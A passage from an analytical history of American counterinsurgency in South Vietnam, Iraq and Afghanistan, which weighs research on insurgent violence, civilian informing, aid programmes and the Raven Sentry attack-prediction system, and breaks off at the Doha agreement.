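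Other scholars give most weight to the weakness of the South Vietnamese state. Saigon's leaders had been divided since a coup overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963, and The Wilson Quarterly describes them as in chronic disarray. Commanders kept nonexistent soldiers on their rolls and pocketed their pay. Westmoreland thought these made up about 10 percent of the force, and another senior American adviser thought 20 percent. On paper, South Vietnam had more than a million men under arms by the end of 1972.

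This explanation can be unfair to the South Vietnamese soldiers who did serve. The enemy killed 39,587 of them in 1972 alone, and more South Vietnamese than Americans died in action in every year from 1965. The cuts in aid would have hurt any army built to rely on American supplies, and the Americans had chosen to build South Vietnam's army that way. But purely military arguments leave out Saigon's weakness. A sealed border or better village security would have given the government more time, but after eight years behind American troops it still could not survive their departure. The Afghan government likewise failed to survive the American withdrawal in 2021.

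## Iraq since 2003

In Iraq the United States invaded and overthrew the government it was fighting, which it had refused to do in North Vietnam. American and British troops crossed the border on 20 March 2003, and American tanks reached the centre of Baghdad within three weeks. By the time President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May, about 140 Americans had died and most Iraqi soldiers had gone home.

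On the night the war began, Bush said its aims were to disarm Iraq, free its people and defend the world from grave danger. His government also hoped that a stable and friendly democracy in Baghdad would be an example to the region. American-led inspectors reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had destroyed its old ones in the early 1990s. Removing Saddam Hussein was the kind of aim that Sullivan found force alone could achieve. A democracy depended on Iraqis taking part in it and accepting its results, and the occupation's first decisions made Sunni Arabs, the minority that had dominated Saddam's state, much less likely to do either.

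### Dissolving the army and purging the Baath party

In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the head of the American-led occupation authority, issued two orders a week apart. One expelled the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath party from public employment and barred ordinary party members from senior posts in ministries, hospitals and universities. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 30,000 to 100,000. The other order dissolved the armed forces, which had employed roughly 400,000 people.

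Together the orders gave a future insurgency a grievance and trained men. Sunni Arabs had held most senior positions in the army and the party, so many of them took the orders as a sign that the new Iraq had no place for them. Former officers knew how to handle explosives and where the old army had stored its weapons, and the occupation had too few troops to guard the depots. With no Iraqi army to keep order, foreign soldiers who mostly spoke no Arabic had to search houses and run checkpoints.

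Bremer argued that the army had already dissolved itself, that its Shiite conscripts would not have come back to serve under Sunni officers, and that Shiite and Kurdish leaders would have seen a recall as the return of the old regime. His argument has some merit, and attacks on American troops had begun before the orders could have had much effect. But American planners had intended to keep part of the army on as paid labour, and after angry protests the occupation began paying former soldiers anyway, so it bore much of the cost of the old army without getting any work from it.

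Later data suggest that exclusion mattered more than lost wages. In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) examined what predicted attacks on American-led and Iraqi forces in Iraq's 104 districts between 2004 and 2008. By their estimate, a district where everyone voted for Sunni parties would have about fifteen times as many attacks per head as one where nobody did. Districts with more unemployment had fewer attacks. This counts against the idea that the insurgency mainly recruited men who needed the money, but it does not show that jobless soldiers stayed out of the insurgency, since the figures describe districts rather than people.

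### Armies that live apart from the population

The force that had beaten Saddam's army so quickly was heavily mechanised. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) argue that heavy mechanisation makes an army worse at counterinsurgency. They assembled data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 to explain why states usually beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so much less often in the twentieth. Whereas Arreguín-Toft attributed a similar trend to mismatched strategies, Lyall and Wilson argue that armies lost contact with the population.

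An army that marches on foot and buys or takes its food locally deals with villagers every day and learns who they are. A mechanised army lives on large bases, brings its own supplies and sees the country from its vehicles, so it finds it harder to tell insurgents from their neighbours and to reward or punish the right people. In the data, states whose armies were more mechanised were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and states whose enemies had outside support.

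Mechanisation spread in the same decades as nationalism, mass media and the end of the colonial empires, so their effects are hard to separate in a comparison across two centuries. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that served in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was one of the most mechanised in the army, while the 101st Airborne had few armoured vehicles and patrolled largely on foot. The 101st built better relations with local people and faced less violence.

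The comparison fits the theory, but the two divisions were not assigned to their areas at random. The 4th had Tikrit, Saddam's home region, while the 101st had Mosul, a more mixed city. The 101st also had an unusual commander, General David Petraeus. Wilson had served on the 101st's planning staff. A much smaller force replaced the division in early 2004, and that November insurgents overran many of Mosul's police stations.

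### The raid cycle

American special operations forces tackled the shortage of information in a different way. From 2003 General Stanley McChrystal commanded a task force that hunted the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq, the most violent of the Sunni insurgent groups. In its early months, by McChrystal's account, bags of captured papers and computers sat unopened in a storeroom because nobody had the time or the languages to go through them. He reorganised the work into a cycle:

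1. Analysts found a suspect through informers, intercepted calls or earlier captures.
2. Drones and other aircraft tracked him until his location was certain.
3. A team raided the house, usually at night, to capture or kill him.
4. Specialists searched the phones, documents and computers from the house, and interrogators questioned the prisoners.
5. Analysts combined the results with other intelligence to pick the next house.

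The raids had always been quick, so McChrystal saved the most time on the last two steps, exploiting and analyzing captured intelligence. He put analysts from several agencies in one room with the raiders and gave junior officers the authority to act. One raid could then lead to another on the same night, before the rest of a cell learned of the first arrest and moved. By McChrystal's figures, the task force's raids rose from fewer than 20 a month in 2004 to about 300 in 2006. In June 2006 it found Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and an air strike killed him.

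But the war got worse during this period. Civilian deaths averaged more than 1,500 a month by August 2006, when the task force was already raiding at about its full rate, and American deaths did not peak until May 2007. The raids may have kept the war from getting even worse, and the journalist Bob Woodward later credited them with much of the improvement that followed. However, the raids could not reverse the trend on their own while the insurgents could replace their losses.

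### What civilians knew

Berman and colleagues built a model in which civilians inform on insurgents when the value of government services and the harm insurgent violence does to the community together outweigh local support for the insurgents. A government can therefore gain informers by providing better services, and insurgents can drive people to inform by being too violent.

To test the claim about services, Berman and colleagues studied the Commander's Emergency Response Program, which gave American officers money for local projects such as repairing wells. Districts that received more of this money had more attacks, because officers spent more in violent areas. The researchers therefore compared changes in spending with changes in violence within each district. From 2007, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year. The average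 over the whole period was 58.6 attacks, so at that rate offsetting all of them would have taken about $37 per resident, three and a half times what the programme spent.

Projects costing less than $50,000 reduced violence several times as much per dollar as larger ones. Before 2007 the programme had no clear effect on violence. The researchers think it improved because troops had moved out of their large bases into the neighbourhoods and better understood what people wanted. The 90 percent of American reconstruction money spent outside the programme, mostly on big projects, did not reduce violence.

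The comparison cannot rule out that officers who spent well also fought well, although the result held when the researchers left out Baghdad, where most of the extra troops went. The records are also imprecise. When one battalion paid for rubbish collection in Baghdad, the owner of a rival rubbish company had gunmen attack the trucks, and the attacks were recorded as insurgency. The effect may not extend to other wars, since Child, in *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, found that the same programme had no discernible effect on violence in Afghanistan.

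*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro 2012) used weekly records from all 104 Iraqi districts between 2004 and 2009 to test what happened when either side killed civilians by accident. Whether a stray round hits someone depends on who happens to be in its path, so the method assumes that the number of accidental deaths in a given week is close to random after accounting for how violent a district already is. The data support this assumption. The number of attacks in a district one week had a correlation of 0.95 with the number the next week, but for civilians killed by coalition forces the correlation was only 0.04.

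Insurgent attacks rose in the week after coalition forces killed civilians and fell in the week after insurgents did. The effects were small. In a district of 500,000 people, the estimates imply that ten civilian deaths caused by the coalition would add about 0.14 attacks the next week, and ten caused by insurgents would prevent about 0.84. In a 2010 draft, Condra and Shapiro reported that the effect lasted less than four weeks. Both effects were statistically clear only in mixed Sunni and Shiite districts. The earlier *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) had found a lasting reaction to civilian deaths in Afghanistan but none in Iraq.

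Condra and Shapiro's explanation was that civilians punished the side responsible for civilian deaths by telling coalition forces more about the insurgents after insurgents killed civilians, and less after the coalition did. They could not observe this directly in 2012. Shaver and Shapiro (2021) later obtained declassified records of tips to coalition forces, and they report in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* that tips fell after government forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. Each additional civilian casualty caused by insurgents led to about 0.2 more tips.

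In a 2015 study of Iraq's growing mobile phone network from 2004 to 2009, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent attacks fell where new towers extended coverage. Insurgents used phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs, but phones also let residents report bombs without anyone seeing them talk to soldiers, and let intelligence agencies listen in. Either tips or eavesdropping could explain the decline. In Africa, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found that coverage made violence more likely, perhaps because governments there were less able to act on what they learned.

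### Why violence fell in 2007

In January 2007 Bush announced the "surge", a reinforcement of about 30,000 troops under Petraeus, who moved soldiers out of large bases and into small posts among the population. By December, American deaths had fallen from 126 a month to 23, and civilian deaths from more than 1,700 to about 500. Both stayed low for several years. *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) compares four explanations for the decline, using a database of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers.

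Biddle and colleagues reject some observers' view that the violence dropped because Sunnis and Shiites had few mixed neighbourhoods left to fight over. The two groups had been fighting for control of these neighbourhoods since February 2006, when al-Qaeda in Iraq bombed a major Shiite shrine, and few remained mixed by mid-2007. But much of the violence took place in Anbar, a province that was almost entirely Sunni before the fighting began. In Baghdad, the Shiite militia called the Mahdi Army cleared mixed areas and then attacked the Sunni areas next door. It still had perhaps half of Sunni central Baghdad left to take when the violence dropped.

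Others gave the credit to the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. It began in Anbar in the autumn of 2006 and spread through a programme called the Sons of Iraq, which paid members $300 a month to guard their own districts. By the end of 2007 it had 100,000 members, many of them former insurgents, at a cost of about $30 million a month. However, Sunni groups had tried to change sides at least four times before:

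| Date | Group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Albu Nimr tribe | A dozen American soldiers supported it. Al-Qaeda in Iraq killed many members and the alliance collapsed. |
| Spring 2005 | Hamza Brigade | It asked for American help, received little, and lost its home town by September. |
| Autumn 2005 | Desert Protectors | A third of the members resigned when the coalition wanted them to serve away from home. |
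| Winter 2005–06 | Anbar People's Council | Al-Qaeda in Iraq killed almost half of the founding elders and the council disbanded. |

In at least three of these cases, the groups failed because they could not survive the reprisals. The later movement faced reprisals too, and a bomb killed its founder, Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha, in 2007. By then, though, American troops lived close enough to protect its members.

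Biddle and colleagues doubted that the surge would have worked without the Awakening, since the reinforcements and new Iraqi recruits together added less than 15 percent to the forces already there, and the American reinforcements would stay only about a year. To test this, they compared how fast violence was changing in the three months before and the three months after the Sons of Iraq started work, in 38 areas where the start date was known. Violence fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month before that date and 5.8 points a month after it, measured against each area's worst month. The pattern favoured a combination of the surge and the Awakening in 24 areas and clearly favoured the surge alone in three. The other 11 were ambiguous.

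They conclude that the surge and the Sunni defections each made the other effective. American troops kept the defectors alive, and the defectors told them who the remaining insurgents were, where they slept and where they had buried their bombs. Once the Sunni threat receded, Shiites needed the Mahdi Army less, and it had begun to prey on them. Its leader, Muqtada al-Sadr, declared a ceasefire in August 2007.

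The evidence from the 38 areas is not conclusive by itself. Violence near its peak often falls soon afterwards whatever anyone does, and the Sons of Iraq may have formed where insurgents were already losing. All 70 interviews were with coalition officers. *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, by Minkov and Tikuisis of Canada's defence research agency, finds that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Berman and colleagues likewise date the fall in violence in Sunni areas from October 2006. This timing weakens the case for crediting the reinforcements alone. It is less of a problem for Biddle and colleagues, because the American colonel who worked with Sheikh Sattar that autumn was already using the methods Petraeus later spread across the country. The four failed attempts are the best evidence that protection mattered.

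### The settlement that did not follow

The Sons of Iraq had signed their contracts with American officers, and many of their leaders asked the Americans to keep Iraqi government forces out of their areas. Biddle and colleagues found no evidence that uncommitted civilians had caused the turnaround by deciding to support the government of Nouri al-Maliki, the Shiite prime minister. The insurgents had made peace with a foreign army that was going to leave, but they had not accepted the Iraqi government's right to rule them.

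Maliki regarded 100,000 armed Sunnis as a threat. His government had agreed to take a fifth of them into the security forces and find civilian work for the rest, but many never got a job, and his forces arrested some of their leaders. The Americans wanted Maliki, their client, to share power, but he feared a coup and the return of Sunni rule.

In the 2010 election, an alliance that most Sunnis supported won 91 seats to Maliki's 89. A court ruling let Maliki form a larger bloc after the vote, and he stayed in office with the acceptance of Iran and the United States. American troops left in December 2011, after the two governments failed to agree on legal immunity for any who stayed. Within days Maliki's government ordered the arrest of the Sunni vice-president. Sunnis set up protest camps across several provinces, and in April 2013 the security forces stormed one of them and killed dozens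 of people.

The United States still had about 50,000 troops in Iraq when Maliki secured his second term, and had not used them as leverage to get Sunnis a larger share of power. Critics of President Barack Obama argue that leaving perhaps 10,000 troops in the country would have restrained Maliki. That seems doubtful given this record, though such a force might have helped the Iraqi army.

### Mosul and the Islamic State

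In June 2010 the American commander in Iraq said that his forces and their Iraqi partners had killed or captured 34 of the 42 top leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq. The group, which later renamed itself the Islamic State, recovered under a new leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, with help from former officers of Saddam's army. The civil war in Syria gave it a sanctuary after 2011, and Maliki's treatment of Sunnis left it with fewer local enemies.

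In June 2014 ISIS took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. Most estimates put the attackers at no more than about 1,500, against a garrison of soldiers and police that numbered in the tens of thousands on paper. The United States had spent more than $20 billion on Iraq's security forces, but many of the men on the rolls did not exist. As in South Vietnam, commanders drew pay for invented soldiers, and Maliki's successor, Haider al-Abadi, later announced that the army had been paying 50,000 of them. The real soldiers had little reason to die for their officers, several of whom fled. Many residents had come to see the mostly Shiite army as an occupying force.

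The Islamic State soon held about a third of the country, which it governed as a state, with taxes and courts, and defended along front lines. That made it vulnerable to conventional war, the kind the United States fights best. The United States returned at Baghdad's invitation with aircraft and about 5,000 troops to advise and direct strikes, while Iraqis fought on the ground. The battle to retake Mosul lasted nine months and killed between 9,000 and 11,000 civilians, according to the Associated Press. By the end of 2017 the Islamic State had lost all its territory in Iraq.

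The fall of Mosul also strengthened Iran. Iraq's leading Shiite cleric responded by calling for volunteers, and tens of thousands joined militias, the most powerful of which Iran had armed and trained. The Iraqi state put the militias on its payroll, and their political allies won seats in parliament. In 2020 an American drone strike at Baghdad airport killed Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian general who directed much of this network. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at Al-Asad, an Iraqi base that housed American troops, and its allied militias continued to attack the base for years.

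### Iraq in late 2026

About 2,500 American troops stayed after the coalition ended its combat role in 2021. They left Al-Asad in January 2026 (Tawfeeq, Najim and Hallam, *Iraq announces full withdrawal of US forces from its federal territory*, 2026) and kept only a presence in the autonomous Kurdish north. The coalition's mission ended on 30 September. In late October the prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, said that no American troops remained in the country, even as advisers (News, *Iraq says no US troops left in the country, not even advisers*, 2026).

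Al-Zaidi argues that the militias have lost their excuse for keeping their weapons. He had given them until 30 September to disarm. In August, the Los Angeles Times' *Officials say U.S. forces on track to complete Iraq pullout* (2026) already described that deadline as unlikely to hold. It is now 30 June 2027. Al-Zaidi says the government has reached agreements with three armed factions and is negotiating with four others. Some of the strongest Iran-backed militias said over the summer that they would not disarm. Al-Zaidi calls the United States a strategic partner and wants its companies in Iraq's oil industry, but he refuses to close the border with Iran, which he says would mean Iraq besieging itself.

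### Costly failure or partial success

Those who call the war a failure can point to the deaths of nearly 4,500 American soldiers before the withdrawal of 2011. Berman and colleagues estimate that at least 100,000 civilians had died by the end of 2008 and that between two and four million people had been driven from their homes. The weapons that justified the invasion did not exist, and the Islamic State grew out of a group that had barely existed in Iraq before the invasion. The US Army's own history of the war, published in 2019, concluded that Iran appeared to be the only victor.

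The war was arguably a partial success, because the new political order has lasted. Saddam's regime is gone, and Iraqis have voted in parliamentary elections from 2005 to 2025. Prime ministers have left office through elections, bargaining or resignation rather than coups. The government lost a third of its territory in 2014 but recovered it, whereas South Vietnam fell within weeks once its army began to collapse. American air power and Iranian help were important to Iraq's recovery. But unlike in South Vietnam, a large part of the population, mainly Shiite, also believed the state was its own and volunteered to defend it.

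Iraq's outcome therefore falls between those of the other American wars. The overthrow of Saddam Hussein, the aim that force could achieve, has lasted for more than twenty years. The government is elected, but it has killed hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2019, and it shares control of armed force with militias that partly answer to Iran. It is friendly to both the United States and Iran, Washington's main enemy in the region. The surge and the raids gave Iraqi leaders several years of relative calm in which to reach a settlement with the Sunnis, but they could not make Maliki want one.

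## Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 to destroy al-Qaeda, which had planned the 11 September attacks from there, and to remove the Taliban government, which had refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. American aircraft and special forces, working with Afghan militias, drove the Taliban from power in about two months. Bin Laden escaped to Pakistan, where American commandos killed him in May 2011.

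The United States spent years trying to build an Afghan state. President Bush called for an Afghan version of the Marshall Plan in April 2002, and that December Congress passed a law supporting a democratic government that would represent all the country's ethnic groups. According to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an office Congress created in 2008 to audit the spending, officials reasoned that Afghans would accept a government that gave them security, schools, roads and jobs. The Taliban would then lose support, and al-Qaeda would have no haven to return to. By August 2021, Congress had appropriated $144.7 billion for reconstruction, and the fighting had cost another $763 billion. More than 2,450 American service members died.

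Congress set up the Afghanistan War Commission in 2021 to study American decisions throughout the war. Its final report is now due in August 2027, a year later than planned, although Congress had not yet passed the extension when the commission submitted its *Interim Report 2026* (2026) in August 2026. In its *Second Interim Report* (2025), which offers themes rather than conclusions, the commission asks whether the United States ever needed a stable Afghan state to protect itself from al-Qaeda. After the withdrawal, President Joe Biden's administration maintained that it could contain terrorists from a distance. In July 2022 an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in central Kabul. The strike supports the administration's claim, but Zawahiri was living there under a Taliban government that had promised not to shelter al-Qaeda.

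### How the Taliban recovered

In December 2001 a conference in Bonn chose an interim government under Hamid Karzai. Nobody invited the Taliban, and over the next few years American officials rejected several Taliban approaches about a settlement. Douglas Lute, who later coordinated policy on the war at the White House, told SIGAR that leaving the Taliban out "set the fuse" for the fall of Kabul. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador, replied that the Taliban had nearly dissolved by 2002 and that nobody could have been expected to see a beaten army as a political force. His argument justifies the exclusion from Bonn better than it justifies the later refusals, when the Taliban were fighting again.

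The United States wanted to keep few troops in the country, so it relied on militia commanders to hunt the remaining Taliban. Some commanders used the Americans and their allies against personal rivals. Nick Carter, a British general who served in the south, said of the governor of Kandahar, Gul Agha Sherzai, "He claimed they were all Taliban, and we believed him." Carter thought the resulting raids drove people into the insurgency. This was a harder form of the identification problem, because the foreigners had informers but could not tell which of them were lying, and a precise strike based on a false report would still hit the wrong person.

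The Taliban's leaders had meanwhile settled in Pakistan, many of them around the city of Quetta, and their fighters could recruit, rest and treat their wounded there. Pakistan helped the United States against al-Qaeda but refused to close this sanctuary to the Afghan Taliban, partly because its generals wanted a friendly force in Kabul as a hedge against India. Washington gave Pakistan billions of dollars in aid but hesitated to press it hard, because many of the coalition's supplies came through Pakistani ports and roads. The Afghanistan War Commission considers Pakistan's refusal an important help to the insurgency. Sanctuary kept the Taliban from being destroyed, but it does not explain how they came to govern villages hundreds of kilometres from the border.

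The Taliban governed partly through courts. SIGAR describes the official courts as slow, corrupt and unlike the way Afghan villages settled disputes. A Taliban judge could decide a quarrel over land or water in days, at little cost, and send armed men to enforce the ruling. Ashley Jackson reported in a study for the Overseas Development Institute that by 2018 the Taliban also supervised schools and clinics that Kabul and foreign donors paid for. People may have used the Taliban's courts because they had no better choice, and the Taliban killed those who defied them, so obedience is weak evidence that people considered Taliban rule legitimate.

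Carter Malkasian, a historian who advised American commanders, gives more weight to identity. He argues that "fighting invaders became part of what it meant to be Afghan", and that the Taliban could claim to defend Islam against an occupier while the government could not. He cites a 2015 survey of 1,657 police officers in which only 11 percent had joined specifically to fight the Taliban. Most had joined to serve their country or earn a salary, and those motives may not have been enough to make them risk their lives.

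A tradition of resistance cannot be the whole explanation, because few Afghans rose to defend the Taliban in 2001 and many welcomed their fall. Tens of thousands of Afghan soldiers and police also died fighting for the government. Abuses by commanders like Sherzai probably made the Taliban's appeal to resistance more convincing than it had been at first.

Some former officials blame the war in Iraq, which drew drones, special forces and senior commanders' attention away from Afghanistan starting in 2003. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network disagrees. She told SIGAR that Afghans "probably got off lightly" with a small American presence, because the troops' actions were unhelpful. More troops could have protected villages from both the Taliban and the militias, but only if their commanders had given up their alliances with militia leaders.

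### A survey about harm

People in a war zone have good reason to lie to a stranger who asks whether they support the insurgents, so *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai 2013) measured support indirectly, through endorsement experiments. Interviewers asked people how strongly they supported policies such as prison reform. They told one randomly chosen group that the Taliban backed the policy, told another that the NATO-led coalition (ISAF) backed it, and mentioned no backer to a third. If the ISAF group supported a policy less than the third group did, the difference measured dislike of ISAF.

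The survey covered 2,754 men in 204 villages in early 2011. Hanson's *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan* lists the five mostly Pashtun provinces where they lived as Helmand, Khost, Kunar, Logar and Urozgan. Interviewers also asked the men whether ISAF or the Taliban had harmed them. Those harmed by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more, but those harmed by the Taliban did not support ISAF any more than others did.

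The researchers attribute the difference to group loyalty, with people excusing harm done by their own side but blaming outsiders for the harm they do. This put ISAF at a large disadvantage. The United Nations attributed about three-quarters of civilian deaths in 2010 to the insurgents, but according to these results, ISAF gained nothing from those deaths. In Iraq, by contrast, Condra and Shapiro had found that attacks fell after insurgents killed civilians.

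The researchers randomly assigned the endorsement each person heard, but ISAF did not harm people at random. Soldiers fought more where the Taliban were strong, and people there may already have favoured the Taliban. The researchers adjusted for differences between people and villages, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it. They also found tentative evidence that aid to people whom ISAF had harmed won back much of the lost support.

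### The experiment in 500 villages

The National Solidarity Programme was Afghanistan's largest development programme, costing $2 billion. It gave a village up to $60,000 for projects such as wells, roads and electricity if the villagers elected a council of men and women to decide how to spend it. In *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2025) studied 500 villages in ten districts to find out whether the programme reduced violence. They chose half at random to join in 2007 and compared them with the rest, which had to wait.

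The American Economic Association's *Development programs in war zones* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 14,000 villagers, conducted in three rounds, and declassified American military records of attacks within 15 kilometres of each village. In the eight interior districts, the development programme reduced violence, improved people's economic position and increased support for the government, and these effects lasted four years. Violence rose in the two districts near the Pakistani border.

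Beath and colleagues attribute the difference between the interior and the border area to who the insurgents were. In the interior, most were local men who needed their neighbours for food, shelter and information. Those neighbours had less reason to help them once the government was providing services. Near the border, many insurgents were outsiders who could retreat to Pakistan. They did not need the villagers' support and could attack the projects to stop the government from benefiting.

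The experiment gives strong evidence that the programme had an effect, but weaker evidence about why the effect differed between districts, because only two districts were near the border and their location was not randomised. The explanation has also changed. An earlier version of the study, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov's *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, reported that the programme had no effect where violence was already high, but by 2025 they had tested initial violence and rejected it as the reason for the difference. The experiment also did not cover the Taliban's heartland in the south. All ten districts were in the north, east, centre and west, according to the project's web page, *Randomised Impact of Evaluation of National Solidarity Programme*.

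A trial in the south was less encouraging. In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, Lyall, Zhou and Imai tested job training, cash and a combination of the two in a trial with 2,597 young people in Kandahar. Training alone had little effect on whom they supported. Cash alone briefly raised their support for the government, but their support for the Taliban then ended up higher than before. The combination raised support for the government for at least eight months.

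Most American aid differed from the village grants. From 2009 the military treated money as a weapon and often judged officers by how much they spent. SIGAR thinks the projects this money funded may have made the problems worse, and Child found no sign that they reduced violence. The village programme may have done better because residents chose the projects, or because most of the study took place in safer areas.

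### A client with interests of its own

The government that all this money was meant to help had its own reasons for resisting reform. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent to do a job, but the agent wants something else and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. An employer can deal with this by checking the work and refusing to pay when it is bad.

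In *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (2018), Stephen Biddle, Julia Macdonald and Ryan Baker apply the idea to American efforts to train and equip foreign armies. Well-governed countries seldom need such help, so the United States tends to give it to weak and corrupt ones, whose leaders often fear their rivals at home more than the insurgents. These leaders depend on patronage and, like Maliki in Iraq, may fear a coup, so reform threatens their hold on power. American advisers cannot see most of what goes on, and the United States hesitates to withdraw aid because doing so would harm its own war effort.

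To see when an American threat to leave would work, suppose that reform gives the president's rivals a 20 percent chance of overthrowing him, and that he is certain to fall if the Americans leave. These numbers are invented.

| What the president believes | Chance he survives if he reforms | Chance he survives if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Americans stay if he reforms; 5% chance they leave if he does not | 80% | 95% |
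| Americans stay if he reforms; 50% chance they leave if he does not | 80% | 50% |
| 90% chance they leave whatever he does | 8% | 10% |

Reform is in the client's interest only in the second row. In the first, he does not believe the American threat to leave. In the third, he believes it, but reform would not change the Americans' minds. The patron's leverage depends on how much the client's behaviour changes the chance that the patron will leave.

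For most of the war, Afghan leaders seem to have been in the first row. In 2010, for instance, investigators recorded Mohammad Zia Salehi, an aide to President Karzai, asking for a bribe to obstruct a case about billions of dollars leaving the country. They arrested him in July, and Karzai had him released within hours. That year Kabul Bank, the country's largest private bank, nearly collapsed after its owners and their friends took about $982 million in loans they never repaid. A brother of the president and a brother of the vice-president were among the main beneficiaries. American money for army and police salaries had passed through the bank and helped hide the losses. The United States kept paying for the war, and in 2011 it had about 100,000 troops in the country.

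American agencies also disagreed about what they wanted. The New York Times reported that the CIA had been paying Salehi while other American officials helped build the case against him. Senior generals visited Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar whom many accused of torture and murder, because he kept the Taliban out. Biddle and colleagues' model has a single patron that wants reform, but many Americans in Afghanistan were willing to trade reform for security or intelligence.

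Foreign money also made the government less dependent on its own people. In 2020 donors gave it about $8.6 billion, almost four times what it raised itself. Only about 10 percent of eligible voters voted in the 2019 presidential election, according to SIGAR. The two leading candidates, Ashraf Ghani and Abdullah Abdullah, each held an inauguration, and American officials attended Ghani's.

The problem can sometimes be solved. In *The Forgotten Front* (2017), Walter Ladwig studied American support for governments in the Philippines, South Vietnam and El Salvador, and found that aid with conditions produced more reform than aid without them. Biddle and colleagues agree that strict conditions and close supervision can help, but they think Washington rarely insists on either. Doing so would have been especially hard in Afghanistan, where American officials were under pressure to spend quickly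 and believed that the Afghan government's collapse would endanger the United States.

### The low-casualty years

The American combat mission formally ended in December 2014. Nearly 500 Americans had died in Afghanistan in 2010, but fewer than 25 died each year from 2015 to 2020. The Taliban had no air force and little that could threaten high-flying jets. American aircraft released 7,423 bombs and missiles in 2019, more than in any year of the troop surge.

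These years are a useful test of the idea that a strong side is defeated because its losses become too great. In the outlasting example, cutting the strong side's losses to a quarter let it fight for 20 years instead of 5. American losses in Afghanistan fell by far more than that, yet the United States still decided to leave.

President Ghani said in January 2019 that more than 45,000 members of the Afghan security forces had been killed since he took office in September 2014, or more than 10,000 a year. The Taliban kept gaining ground, and by the last years of the war they held more territory than at any time since 2001, according to SIGAR. Michael McKinley, the American ambassador from 2014 to 2016, recalled that some officials already saw "an eroding stalemate" and talked about a collapse.

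President Donald Trump at first accepted his advisers' plan to stay. In August 2017 he promised to base the withdrawal on conditions rather than timetables, and he sent several thousand more troops. By 2018 he had lost confidence in the plan, and his envoys opened direct talks with the Taliban. Biden had opposed the surge as vice-president and also wanted to leave.

Mack expected a war's burdens to divide the stronger country until its government gave up, but this war caused little protest. Many of the soldiers and officials the Commission interviewed thought Americans had largely forgotten it. The United States also had less at stake, since bin Laden was dead and most of al-Qaeda's leaders were elsewhere. Nobody could say when the Afghan government would be able to survive on its own, and a war with no clear end can seem pointless even when its burdens are light.

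However, the test is imperfect. Low losses probably helped the United States stay for six more years, which would have been difficult at 500 deaths a year. Two consecutive presidents also wanted to leave, and a different one might have stayed. American deaths were especially low in the last year and a half partly because the Taliban had agreed to stop attacking departing troops.

### Raven Sentry

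As troops and surveillance aircraft left, the remaining intelligence officers had fewer ways to learn about coming attacks. In 2019 they began developing an AI system, Raven Sentry, to warn of attacks on district and provincial centres. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who was chief of staff of the coalition's intelligence section in Kabul, describes the project in *Raven Sentry* (Spahr 2024).

The team trained the system on three databases of past attacks. For each attack, analysts went back several weeks and looked for unusual activity at nearby mosques, meeting places and routes that insurgents had used before. Some patterns were very old, and the Taliban sometimes attacked the same places at the same time of year as Afghan fighters had attacked Soviet forces in the 1980s. Once trained, the system worked as follows:

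1. It took in 17 commercial sources of geographical data, along with news and social media. Satellite images proved more useful than social media. The team used only unclassified data, so that civilian engineers could work on it and Afghan partners could see the results.
2. It looked for unusual activity, such as movement along an old infiltration route or a market that closed early.
3. It adjusted the risk for background conditions. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30 percent lit and it was not raining.
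4. When several signs together pushed the risk above a threshold, it issued a warning for a particular place and period, sometimes with an estimate of the deaths to expect.
5. Analysts compared the warning with other intelligence before anyone acted on it.

In October 2020, analysts judged the system about 70 percent accurate and began using it full-time. In tests on at least 41 attacks in five violent provinces, it gave more than 48 hours' warning in most cases.

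Spahr does not say how often the system gave false alarms, and without that number the 70 percent figure is hard to interpret. Suppose the system makes 1,000 weekly forecasts and an attack follows in 50 of those weeks. If it predicts 70 percent of the attacks and correctly predicts no attack in 70 percent of the quiet weeks, it will give 35 correct warnings and 285 false ones, so about one warning in nine will be right. The real system may have done much better. The team accepted some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening, because they wanted to miss few attacks.

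Spahr took part in the project and clearly believes in it, but he acknowledges its weaknesses. Its early predictions were sometimes wrong and hard to understand, people had to prepare much of the data by hand, and analysts could come to trust it too much. He also expected insurgents to learn to deceive such systems.

Analysts could use the system to predict where the Taliban might attack, but not whether an Afghan garrison would fight, which was the more important question in 2021. Senior officials did not need AI to see the general trend. Gene Aloise, SIGAR's acting head, told reporters that its quarterly reports had recorded more and more districts falling to the Taliban. "You could predict the future based on what we were saying," he said (quoted in Defense One, 2025).

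### The Doha agreement and the collapse

The United States negotiated its departure with the Taliban in Doha, the capital of Qatar, without the Afghan government.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
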